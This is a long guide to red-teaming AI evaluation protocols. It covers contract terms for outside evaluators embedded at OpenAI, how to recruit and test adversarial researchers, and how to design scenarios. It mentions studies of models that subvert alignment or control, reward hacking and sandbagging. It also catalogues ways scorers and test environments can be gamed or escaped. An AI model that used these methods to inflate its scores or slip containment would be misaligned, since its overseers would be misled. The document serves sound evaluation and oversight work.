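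METR and Redwood Research, both safety organisations, each embedded one researcher at OpenAI in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They were accompanied on site and worked on company devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public on 22 October, 72 days after the exercise ended. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

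In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said these agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

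Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. That is up to 24 person-months, compared with about six person-weeks for METR and Redwood's exercise. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms during training, evaluations and internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

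UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can examine material including relevant code and datasets, training results with the available reasoning and rewards, and intermediate versions of models. OpenAI limits this access to agreed claims, models and periods. It also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest candidates. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, or for security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

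METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within that run, according to OpenAI's announcement, which is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The two organisations also intend to assess OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled the scope. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the assessment of the training run is less extensive than METR proposed.

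Transluce's agreement is the closest of the four to a red team for an evaluation protocol. Its staff will examine the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking in its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December, with access to selected evaluations, a large number of transcripts and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations intend to follow this with a second stage of about eight weeks in early 2027, which should include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. Transluce could then examine the decision rule as well as the tests.

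Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and will use its tools to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Thezvi compares this to contract work for OpenAI, and points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Critics objected mainly to the narrow scope and the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also reports that Apollo must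 involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list. Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI can approve team members in many cases and can set different terms for each organisation.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and follow a set process to get statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most to the safety claims under assessment.

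In December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope of the assessment as one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said it covered the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could request more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side publicly named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly where the limit on access is.

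The published terms support the critics on one point, since Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It is harder to judge whether Apollo has enough access to answer its questions. One training run could show that training encouraged subversion in that case, but it couldn't show that training in general did not encourage it. Nightingale expects that Apollo will probably have to report an inconclusive result.

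### Scope and access

The scope clause should incorporate the charter and list the evidence the red team needs for each claim it will attack. Apollo had published its four questions when the pilot was announced, yet less than three weeks later its head of research and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing about how much training the questions covered. The institute's charter already identifies the tasks and the scorer, so its contract should also list the records of discarded attempts and the versions of the agent the red team can run.

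The charter sets out how the red team can request more access, and the contract can add that the red team may publish any refusal. For example, OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that is not enough, it can also raise its concerns with the committee directly.

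The access clause also needs a deadline for the developer to answer requests. A two-week wait for a reply uses up half of an engagement of 20 working days. The contract could extend the engagement by one day for each day a reply is late.

### Payment and conflicts of interest

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by subsidising their use of its models, though some decline. It promises that payment never depends on the results. Apollo asks to be paid fair market value and refuses work where payment depends on the outcome. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing, devices and workspace.

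The ban on payment for results prevents a sponsor from buying a favourable conclusion. A bonus for each break would create the opposite bias, because the red team would profit from presenting a trivial fault as a serious one. A fixed fee for an agreed amount of work avoids both problems. A bounty has to pay for results, so it depends more on independent judges and a precise definition of a break.

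Even a red team paid a fixed fee may feel pressure to please the sponsor, because it hopes for more work. If it expects ten equal contracts, nine-tenths of that income is still at stake when it delivers its first report. An unpaid evaluator also depends on the sponsor for future access. METR acknowledges this pressure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It says that its need for good working relationships affected how it designed the exercise and how readily it resisted redactions. It also says that in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A sponsor can reduce the pressure by committing to several engagements in advance, whatever the red team finds in the first.

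A conflict-of-interest clause can borrow from Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it refuses work that would misrepresent its research. The published rules don't mention sales of other products to those organisations. Apollo also offers a monitoring product, so a sponsor considering Apollo as an evaluator should ask about such sales.

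Both sides should also disclose talks about investments, acquisitions and jobs. Thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Readers need to know about such talks, even though they don't show that Goodfire's findings will be biased. The institute most needs to know whether the red team also works for the developer whose agent the protocol tests.

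Each Transluce staff member needs OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, but the contract should require the sponsor to give written reasons for a rejection so that it can't quietly exclude a known critic.

### Confidentiality and ownership of findings

OpenAI published excerpts from several of its testing agreements in November 2025. They are illustrative, so a particular tester may not have had all of these terms. One excerpt treats the agreement's terms, the tester's own work product and what the tester learns about OpenAI as confidential. The tester may use this information only to perform services for OpenAI. Information that is already public, or that the tester properly obtained elsewhere, is exempt.

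Such a definition would cause particular trouble when a red team attacks a protocol, because different organisations often use the same benchmarks, scorers and contractors. If the institute's red team found a flaw in a scoring tool that five other institutes use, it could not warn them without permission under these terms. The contract should let the red team alert other affected organisations after a fixed period, through coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before publishing it.

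Another excerpt makes a tester's findings about a model confidential if OpenAI has not released the model by the proposed publication date. This protects a product before its launch, but it also keeps the findings confidential if OpenAI decides that the model is too dangerous to release. A third excerpt lifts many restrictions after two years, but not those on trade secrets. A fixed expiry date is also useful for a protocol, since the sponsor will probably have replaced the tasks by then.

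OpenAI's ownership terms either let the tester keep the right to use its work for research and education, or give OpenAI ownership and license that right back to the tester. Both versions require the use to be non-commercial and OpenAI to approve any publication. This may suit a university, but a contractor needs to apply what it learned from one client to its paid work for the next. The institute could own the report and the examples that reveal its questions, and leave the red team free to reuse its general methods.

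### Publication review and redaction

The contract excerpts require testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and they don't limit the reasons OpenAI can refuse. OpenAI explains in the accompanying blog post that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A contract should limit refusals to those two grounds, because a tester can't enforce a statement that appears only in a blog post.

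A better term in one agreement may not carry over to the next. The four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, could decide which of their non-public information METR disclosed, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and it notes that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the resulting post. Communications staff have a reason to care how a finding looks, so a sponsor that wants a review for accuracy should give the job to technical staff who did not build the protocol.

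Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it finds that an evaluation works on released models but fails on an internal one, its public report will omit the failure. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings.

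When a sponsor removes material, the published report should include a redaction statement that says what was removed, at whose request, and whether the removal affects the conclusions. METR's Frontier Risk Report has a short statement that, except where noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR made that judgement itself, and acknowledges that companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text. In the pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions.

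Apollo has agreed to stronger terms with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It can publish what it learned from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

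An employee may tell the red team that the evaluation team reruns any test with a surprising result, a habit the written procedure may not mention. The red team then needs the run records to prove that this happens. Its contract should let it request records on the basis of a conversation, even if it can't publish the conversation itself. The contract should also name who decides whether a detail is too hazardous to publish and set a deadline for the decision.

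### Retesting and ending the contract

After METR and Redwood's pilot, OpenAI reported fixing the flaws, but no evaluator has confirmed it. A red-team contract should therefore include a retesting clause. The sponsor should reserve part of the fee and several working days for the retest, and keep the red team's accounts open until it is finished. The red team should try variations on its original attack, because a repair can block the demonstrated attack without fixing the flaw. Until the retest is complete, the sponsor should describe any repair as self-reported.

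METR allowed companies to leave the Frontier Risk Report exercise silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. This probably made it easier to recruit participants for a process with no established model, but it also means that readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, the published results will be too favourable. When an exercise has only one sponsor, a silent exit can keep the public from learning that it took place.

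The November agreements with OpenAI partly avoid this problem because the parties announced them before most of the work began, so people will notice if no report appears. The institute can do the same by publishing the start date, the claim under attack and the expected date of the report. If either side ends the contract early, both should be able to say so and give their reasons. The institute should pay for the work completed, and the red team should keep its right to publish what it has already found, subject to the usual review.

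### Legal safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people for good-faith research done within agreed rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues observed that AI companies' terms of service can deter independent safety research, since researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. They proposed a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspensions. Researchers would still have to follow accepted practices for disclosing vulnerabilities.

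*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up by Longpre and colleagues, called for standard reports of AI flaws, company programmes to receive them and a way to pass them to other affected developers. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, introduced a safe-harbour text for AI research that organisations can adopt. These measures are voluntary, and one company's promise doesn't bind another company or a public prosecutor.

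A sponsor can authorise a hired red team to attack only the systems that the sponsor controls. The institute can authorise an attack on its own scorer, but tests that run on a cloud provider's machines may need the provider's permission in addition to the developer's consent. All permissions should be in writing and should cover honest mistakes, provided the red team stops and reports them promptly. People who enter a bounty have no individual contract, so they need the same protection in its public rules.

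Employees who help a red team also take a risk. According to thezvi, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with outside work on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately. The newsletter takes no position on whether the firings were justified, but warns that they may discourage others from talking to outside evaluators. A sponsor can reassure staff by telling them in writing what they may discuss, and by promising not to punish anyone who answers the red team's questions within those limits.

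### Clauses that protect or weaken independence

| Clause | Protects independence | Weakens independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Names each claim and the evidence needed to test it | Leaves "agreed access" for later negotiation |
| Access | Sets a deadline for requests and lets the red team publish refusals | Lets the sponsor choose every interviewee and refuse requests privately |
| Payment | Pays a fixed fee for agreed work | Makes the fee or its renewal depend on the conclusion |
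| Conflicts of interest | Requires both sides to disclose investments, product sales and acquisition talks | Lets the sponsor reject team members without giving reasons |
| Confidentiality | Covers listed information until a fixed date | Covers all findings and the contract's own terms |
| Ownership of findings | Lets the red team reuse its methods and warn others with the same flaw | Requires the sponsor's permission for any later use |
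| Publication review | Gives the sponsor a fixed period to comment on accuracy and security | Requires written approval without limiting the grounds for refusal |
| Redaction | Requires a redaction statement and gives an oversight body the full report | Forbids the red team to disclose redactions |
| Retesting | Pays the red team to test repairs before the sponsor calls them complete | Ends access when the red team delivers its report |
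| Termination | Requires public notice of the start and of any early end | Allows either side to leave silently |
| Safe harbour | Obtains permission from every system owner and protects staff who help | Withdraws protection after an honest mistake |

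## Finding and qualifying adversarial researchers

A red team needs people who can break an evaluation, and they sometimes turn up in exercises that have another purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic paid outsiders to attack filters that block dangerous questions and answers. An AI judge compared each answer the attackers obtained with a list of expected points. The most successful attackers mainly exploited this judge, earning credit for answers that were very long or that addressed a related but harmless question. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the evaluation protocol, rather than the safeguards, appeared to be the weakest component.

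It took skill with prompts to get those answers and scientific knowledge to recognise that they were of little use to a criminal. A sponsor that recruits only for skill with prompts may not learn which of the resulting passes are false.

### The skills each part of a protocol calls for

| Skill | Parts of the protocol | What the person should be able to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement and statistics | Claim, decision rule, report | Show that a score does not support the claim, or that chance or a different way of counting attempts could reverse the decision |
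| Software security | Environment, automated scorer | Find where a submission can reach the answers, influence its own mark or leave the test environment |
| Model elicitation | Elicitation | Get better work from the same model with other prompts, tools or training, and tell inability from refusal |
| Subject expertise | Tasks, scorer | Recognise impossible or unrepresentative tasks, and judge whether a passing answer does the job |
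| Human and AI judging | Scorer | Find wrong answers that a judge accepts and right answers that it rejects, and measure how often judges disagree |

One person rarely has all five skills, because people learn them in different jobs. A penetration tester, who breaks into computer systems at the owner's request, needs only one attack to work, while a statistician wants to know how often an attack works and how much it changes the result. Skill in elicitation comes mostly from recent practice with particular models, and subject expertise can take a whole career to build. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) similarly write in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that staff who attack their own company's models usually understand the technology but may have little training in languages, law or history.

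### A team for the invented case

The institute's charter calls for a blind team, a source-aware team and an insider, and six people could fill these roles. The blind team needs an elicitation specialist and, because the 200 tasks are about computer security, someone who solves computer-security problems for a living. The source-aware team needs a software security engineer to attack the script and a measurement specialist to attack the reasoning that turns 200 marks into one recommendation. The insider is the fifth person. The sixth, a specialist in judging, could join the source-aware team for five days to mark a sample of attempts by hand and compare the marks with the script's. If the institute used an AI judge instead of a script, the judging specialist would be needed full-time.

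Over 20 working days, the team would use 105 person-days. A sponsor that can afford only two people should probably choose the security engineer and the measurement specialist, and buy a few days from the others. The engineer should then attack the protocol blind before reading the scorer's code, because an attack made after reading the code is no longer blind.

### Where candidates come from

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists individual experts, academic groups, specialist firms and public challenges as sources of the company's outside testers. A sponsor red-teaming an evaluation protocol can use the same sources, and should add people who build benchmarks. The strengths and gaps below are judgements about a typical candidate.

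| Source | Main strength | Usual gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security testing | Finds routes that designers did not intend, and is used to working within rules | Little statistics, and little interest in scores that are too low |
| Benchmark construction | Knows from experience how tasks and scorers go wrong | Shares the builders' assumptions, and may have built part of the protocol |
| Academic groups | Measurement and deep subject knowledge | Little practice in attacking running systems |
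| Bounty communities | Great variety of people and methods | Often anonymous, and drawn to flaws with a quick demonstration |
| Open competitions | A record of results that the sponsor can inspect | The record usually concerns attacks on models |

The bounty and competition communities are large. *Making Markets for Information Security* (2022) counted 14,371 researchers behind the publicly listed reports on HackerOne, the bug-bounty company, between 2014 and 2021. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people in one competition made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. The HackerOne researchers targeted ordinary software and the competitors targeted AI models, so a good record in either is only indirect evidence that someone can break an evaluation.

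*What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) describes an open challenge from August 2025 in which OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for new vulnerabilities in its gpt-oss models. The categories included reward hacking, sandbagging and evaluation awareness, all of which can make a test result wrong. Someone who found a new example has probably thought hard about how models behave under test. Weedon asks how the findings would affect decisions and who decided what counted as evidence. A recruiter should also ask who decided what counted as evidence in any competition listed on a candidate's CV.

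### How programmes have selected people

OpenAI starts from the subjects it wants to test. For GPT-4, it prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. Ahmad and colleagues also consider languages, location, age and professional background, and they recommend preparing questions or starting hypotheses for each area of testing. This method also suits an evaluation if the sponsor replaces the subjects with parts of the protocol. For example, the sponsor could ask the measurement specialist whether two honest analysts could reach different recommendations from the same 200 marks.

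A sponsor can list the skills it wants and still recruit a team that lacks some of them. Gillespie and colleagues report that OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts on GPT-4, but that most had a background in cybersecurity or in trust and safety, the work of keeping online platforms free of abuse. A sponsor should therefore compare its recruits' skills with its list before work begins.

Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, nearly all of them through a public announcement. Applicants described their experience of jailbreaking and answered open-ended questions, and the model Claude 3 Opus scored the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited those with high scores. Most had some experience, and a fair number hunted bugs full time.

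Sharma and colleagues estimate that only 183 of the 405 invitees became active, by the modest standard of at least 15 queries to the system and three blocks by the filters. A sponsor that runs an open exercise should therefore expect at least half its invitees not to become active.

The exercise can't show whether the scores predicted success, because applicants with low scores never got a chance to try. Applicants can also get an AI to write their answers, and the model that scores them may reward length or confident vocabulary, as the jailbreak judge did. Such scores can narrow 800 applications to a manageable number for people to read with little effort, but they are weak evidence that the institute should show an applicant its scorer.

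### How unevenly people find flaws

In open exercises, a few people usually produce a large share of the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made 8,648 successful attacks on AI agents. The average is about 19 each, but contributions followed a Pareto distribution, with a small minority accounting for much of the total. The organisers acknowledge that this minority disproportionately influenced the results.

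Bug bounty platforms can also depend on a few people. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) found that the most productive person on the platform OBB had reported more than 23,000 instances of one common type of website flaw. According to the paper, the platform would probably lose a large part of its new reports if a few such people left.

Evidence from bug bounties suggests that hiring one star researcher is not enough. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 programmes on HackerOne and found that each researcher can expect to discover only a limited number of bugs within a single programme. In their model, a researcher who has found one bug finds another with probability β, which is below 1, so the probability of stopping after exactly k further finds is β^k(1 − β). If β were 0.5 (an invented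 value), only about 3% of researchers would find five or more further bugs. Maillart and colleagues attribute this limit to each researcher's particular mix of skills and habits of mind, which exposes some bugs and leaves others hidden.

The two results are compatible. On a bounty platform, a researcher can repeat one trick on thousands of websites, but a sponsor has only one protocol, so its situation is closer to that of a single bounty programme. Maillart and colleagues also found that the number of bugs rose more than proportionally with the number of researchers. This may be partly because programmes with more bugs attract more people, but the finding still favours adding a different researcher over extending the first one's contract.

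Discoveries also slow down. Across the 35 programmes, the rate fell roughly as 1/t^0.4 after launch, which would put it at about a third of its first-week level by the sixteenth week. Some of that decline occurred because researchers moved to newer programmes, so it only partly reflects how hard the remaining bugs were to find. A red team under contract can't leave in the same way. Still, a sponsor that repeats its exercise every year should replace some of the members each time and keep those whose findings nobody else made.

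### A work-sample test and its errors

The most direct way to test whether candidates can break an evaluation is to let them try. The sponsor gives each candidate a small protocol containing planted flaws and counts how many the candidate finds in a fixed time.

Suppose there are ten planted flaws and the pass mark is six. If a candidate finds each flaw independently with probability p, the chance of passing is

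P(pass) = Σ C(10, k) p^k (1 − p)^(10 − k), summed over k from 6 to 10.

A weak candidate (p = 0.3) passes about 5% of the time, and a strong one (p = 0.7) about 85% of the time. Raising the pass mark would fail more weak candidates but also more strong ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

| Pass mark out of 10 | Passes if p = 0.3 | Passes if p = 0.5 | Passes if p = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
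| 5 | 15% | 62% | 95% |
| 6 | 5% | 38% | 85% |
| 7 | 1% | 17% | 65% |

A longer test reduces both errors. With 20 flaws and a pass mark of 11, a weak candidate passes about 2% of the time and a strong one about 95%. This test takes the candidate roughly twice as long.

How far the sponsor can trust a pass also depends on how many of the applicants are strong. If six of 30 candidates are strong and the rest are weak, about five strong candidates and one weak one will pass the ten-flaw test. If only two are strong, on average fewer than two strong candidates and more than one weak one will pass, so nearly half of those who pass will be weak. This is a reason to screen applications before the test, even crudely. Retakes also let more weak candidates pass. A candidate with p = 0.3 who may take three equivalent tests has a 14% chance of passing at least one.

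A single pass mark for everyone also works against specialists. Suppose the ten flaws consist of two for each of the five skills. A specialist who is certain to find the two in their own field, but has a 30% chance of finding each of the other eight, will reach a pass mark of six only 19% of the time. Five such specialists, one from each field, would together find all ten. The sponsor should therefore mark each field separately and check that the proposed team covers every field. The overall pass mark is better suited to choosing a generalist or a team leader.

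The test needs sound components as well as flawed ones, and a limit on false reports, because counting only the flaws found would reward a candidate who reports everything as broken. It should also include flaws that make scores too low, since a test of only exploitable scorers would mostly select security testers. Candidates should be free to use AI tools that attack benchmarks, such as BenchJack, because the team will use them on the job. Interviewers can then check whether candidates understand what the tool found, how much it would change the result and what a repair would have to do.

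A work sample can show how people behave as well as what they know. Anthropic's application form asked about ethics, but applicants can easily guess the right answers. The institute could place a harmless decoy system where candidates can reach it during the test, and list it as out of bounds. It would reject any candidate who entered the decoy, however many flaws they had found.

The percentages above assume, not quite correctly, that all the flaws are equally hard to find and that finding one doesn't help with the next. Candidates who pass have also shown only that they can find the kinds of flaw the test's author thought of. The sponsor should keep each member's test score and later compare it with their contribution to the real exercise. After a few exercises, the sponsor will know whether the scores predict contributions.

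### Identity, access and personal conflicts

Vetting should depend on what a person will see. Members of the source-aware team may see the scorer and all 200 tasks, so a leak from them would ruin the evaluation. The institute should confirm the identity of everyone it hires, but reserve slower checks, such as a government security clearance, for people with that level of access. A clearance can take months, so the process has to start long before the 20 working days begin.

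A sponsor may not be able to identify the person behind a strong online record. *Making Markets for Information Security* reports that only 3,700 of the 14,371 HackerOne researchers it covers had given a location, and they could write whatever they liked. A recruiter can at least check that the record belongs to the candidate by asking them to send an agreed message from that account. People who want to stay anonymous can still enter a bounty on the public copy, which uses invented tasks.

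A new Californian law on AI auditors has rules on personal conflicts of interest that a sponsor could adopt now. The news organisation CalMatters provides the text in *AB 1405* (2026). An audit firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited organisation with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or seek a job with the audited organisation during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from accepting such a job for 12 months afterwards. The enacted version doesn't, so a sponsor worried about auditors being rewarded with jobs later has to write that rule itself.

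The institute should apply these rules to both the protocol and the developer whose agent it tests. The rules leave out some conflicts common in a small field. A doctoral student may be reluctant to embarrass a supervisor who designed the benchmark, and the creator of a competing benchmark may be too keen to discredit it. Banning everyone with such a tie could remove most of the people who understand the subject. It is usually enough to record the tie, keep the person away from the component it concerns and leave decisions on findings to the independent adjudicators. Candidates should also say whether they have seen the protocol, because someone who has read the scorer can no longer be on the blind team.

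### Pay and exposure to disturbing material

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each jailbreak report and paid $95,000 in all. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants worked for 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Average pay was therefore about $20 an hour, or between $13 and $29 across the interval. Payment depended on success, so a participant could work for many hours and earn little. Dziemian and colleagues had a prize pool of $40,000 for 464 entrants, or about $86 per entrant.

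These sums may attract people who enjoy the challenge or want a reputation, but the institute needs particular specialists for 20 days and should expect to match the daily rates they could earn elsewhere. It should also pay candidates for taking the work-sample test, because a full unpaid day will put off people who already have plenty of work. Gillespie and colleagues note that AI companies have compensated some outside experts with credits for using their models, job opportunities or prestige. A sponsor that relies on such rewards will recruit mainly people who can afford to work without a fee.

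Incentives affect results as well as recruitment. Anthropic counted an answer as a success once it had half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and participants had no financial reason to go further. Sharma and colleagues accept that sufficient incentives might have led to more powerful attacks. If the institute pays researchers for a single undeserved pass, it may never learn that the same flaw could have produced many more.

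Some protocols test how models respond to requests about violence, abuse or self-harm, and the people who red-team these protocols have to read the transcripts. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that AI red-teamers' unmet mental health needs are a workplace safety concern. Playing a part may also harm testers, because they have to imagine what an abuser or a terrorist would ask for. Gillespie and colleagues describe the risk of moral injury, which is distress at having acted against one's own values. They add that there is little research on red-teamers, so much of the evidence for harm comes from studies of social media content moderators, some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

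A red team can often attack an evaluation without reading the worst material. To show that a scorer rewards long answers, for example, it can submit long answers about cookery. The subject expert and the judging specialist have less choice because they must judge whether real answers deserve their marks. The sponsor can warn them what the transcripts contain, let them refuse a topic without losing pay, and limit how long they read each day. Contact with others who do the same work also helps, according to Gillespie and colleagues, so a confidentiality clause should leave members free to discuss their working conditions and to speak openly to a therapist.

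Counting how many people use a counselling service is a poor way to check whether these measures are working. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who called an event safe because nobody had used the therapists on call. People may stay away because of stigma or fear of losing work. Contractors often have no counselling service, in which case the sponsor should include the cost of counselling in their fee.

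### What formal qualifications cover

The European Union has detailed rules on who may attack the computer systems of banks and other large financial firms. In threat-led penetration testing, testers imitate real attackers against a firm's live systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets these minimum requirements for outside testers:

- a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red-team testing, and at least two more testers with two years each;
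- at least five references from earlier assignments, and combined participation by the team in at least five;
- detailed CVs, copies of suitable certifications, and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence;
- knowledge of the firm's business, reconnaissance, risk management, exploit development, physical penetration, social engineering and vulnerability analysis, and the ability to communicate findings.

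The rules also require testers to be separate from staff of the same company who supply intelligence about likely attackers, and to remove their tools and securely delete compromised passwords when they finish. In exceptional circumstances, a financial firm may hire testers who don't meet some of the requirements, if it deals with the resulting risks and records how. The European Commission included this exception because suitable testers may not be available.

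The institute could use most of these terms to hire a security engineer, but applying them to the whole team would shut out good candidates. A statistician who has exposed faults in a dozen benchmarks would have no penetration-testing assignments to list, and few people can have spent five years attacking evaluations of AI agents. A team could also meet every requirement without knowing how to design a fair test, elicit a model's best work or check an AI judge.

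Registration in California will show even less about an auditor's skill. State law requires the Government Operations Agency to open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law, so many attacks on evaluation protocols would fall outside it. To register, an auditor submits contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of its services, the state laws under which it works and a standard operating procedure, but does not take an examination.

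The law requires the people on an audit to have, as a group, the knowledge and skills to do it competently. The audit firm judges this itself, although the agency can investigate complaints and remove a firm that breaks the rules. The registry must also carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state. According to the text on CalMatters, the agency may adopt further standards of competence.

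The operating procedure may be the registry's most useful document for a sponsor. In it, auditors must explain the basis for any claim about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods, though they may redact trade secrets. The institute could ask every candidate firm for the same explanation today. A firm that has measured how many planted flaws its staff find, and how many false reports they make, will have a better answer than one that can only list its certificates.

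## Designing the test scenarios

Even a skilled red team can spend its 20 days on whatever its members find most interesting. A test scenario directs some of that effort at one suspected flaw and specifies in advance which results would confirm or refute the suspicion.

### From the protocol's parts to a ranked list

The sponsor starts by listing the parts of the protocol and how each could produce a falsely high score, a falsely low score or a containment failure. This table does so for the invented institute's 200 tasks, where 80 passes lead to extra safeguards.

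| Part | False high | False low | Containment failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim and tasks | The answers are public | Some tasks are impossible as written | A fictional target has the name of a real website |
| Elicitation | Staff retry failed attempts until one passes | The agent lacks a standard tool | The prompt does not list the systems that are out of bounds |
| Environment | The agent can reach the reference answers | A service that the task needs keeps crashing | A network connection is open |
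| Scorer | The script passes empty work | The script rejects a correct answer in an unusual format | The script runs submissions on an unprotected machine |
| Decision rule | Crashed tasks drop out of the total | Every disputed attempt counts as a failure | Staff may restart a stopped run without knowing the cause |
| Report | Failed runs are missing | The small computing budget is missing | A security alert is missing |

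The builders know the parts best, but the red team should fill in its own version before it sees theirs. For the scorer, Wang and colleagues recommend asking, for each input it reads, what would happen if the agent controlled that input.

The list will be too long to test in full, so the sponsor ranks it by effect on the decision. Suppose the agent got 70 passes in the institute's first test. The recommendation is wrong only if flaws in the protocol prevented at least ten more passes. A missing tool that affects 40 tasks could do that, but one badly worded task could not, even if everyone is sure it exists. A leaked answer would have raised the count, so it can't have caused a wrong recommendation this time, although it could for the next agent.

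A rough way to rank the flaws is to multiply the chance that each flaw exists, the chance that it would reverse the decision, and the harm of a wrong decision, then divide by the cost of the test. These estimates will be guesses, but writing them down lets people argue about them. Small errors in the same direction can add up, so ten suspect tasks should be tested together in one scenario. Containment failures should stay out of this ranking because they can harm outsiders whatever the score. The safety officer checks for them before the first run.

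### The scenario card

Each flaw near the top of the list gets a scenario card, a short plan with seven entries.

| Entry | What the team writes |
| --- | --- |
| Hypothesis | One suspected flaw, with the direction and likely size of the error |
| Attacker | Blind, source-aware or insider, and the motive to imitate |
| Access | The files, tools and model versions available |
| Budget | Person-days, computing and number of attempts |
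| Success test | The observation that would count as a break |
| Stop condition | The events that end the run early, and the point at which the team gives up |
| Comparison run | The same procedure with the suspected cause removed, or with honest work |

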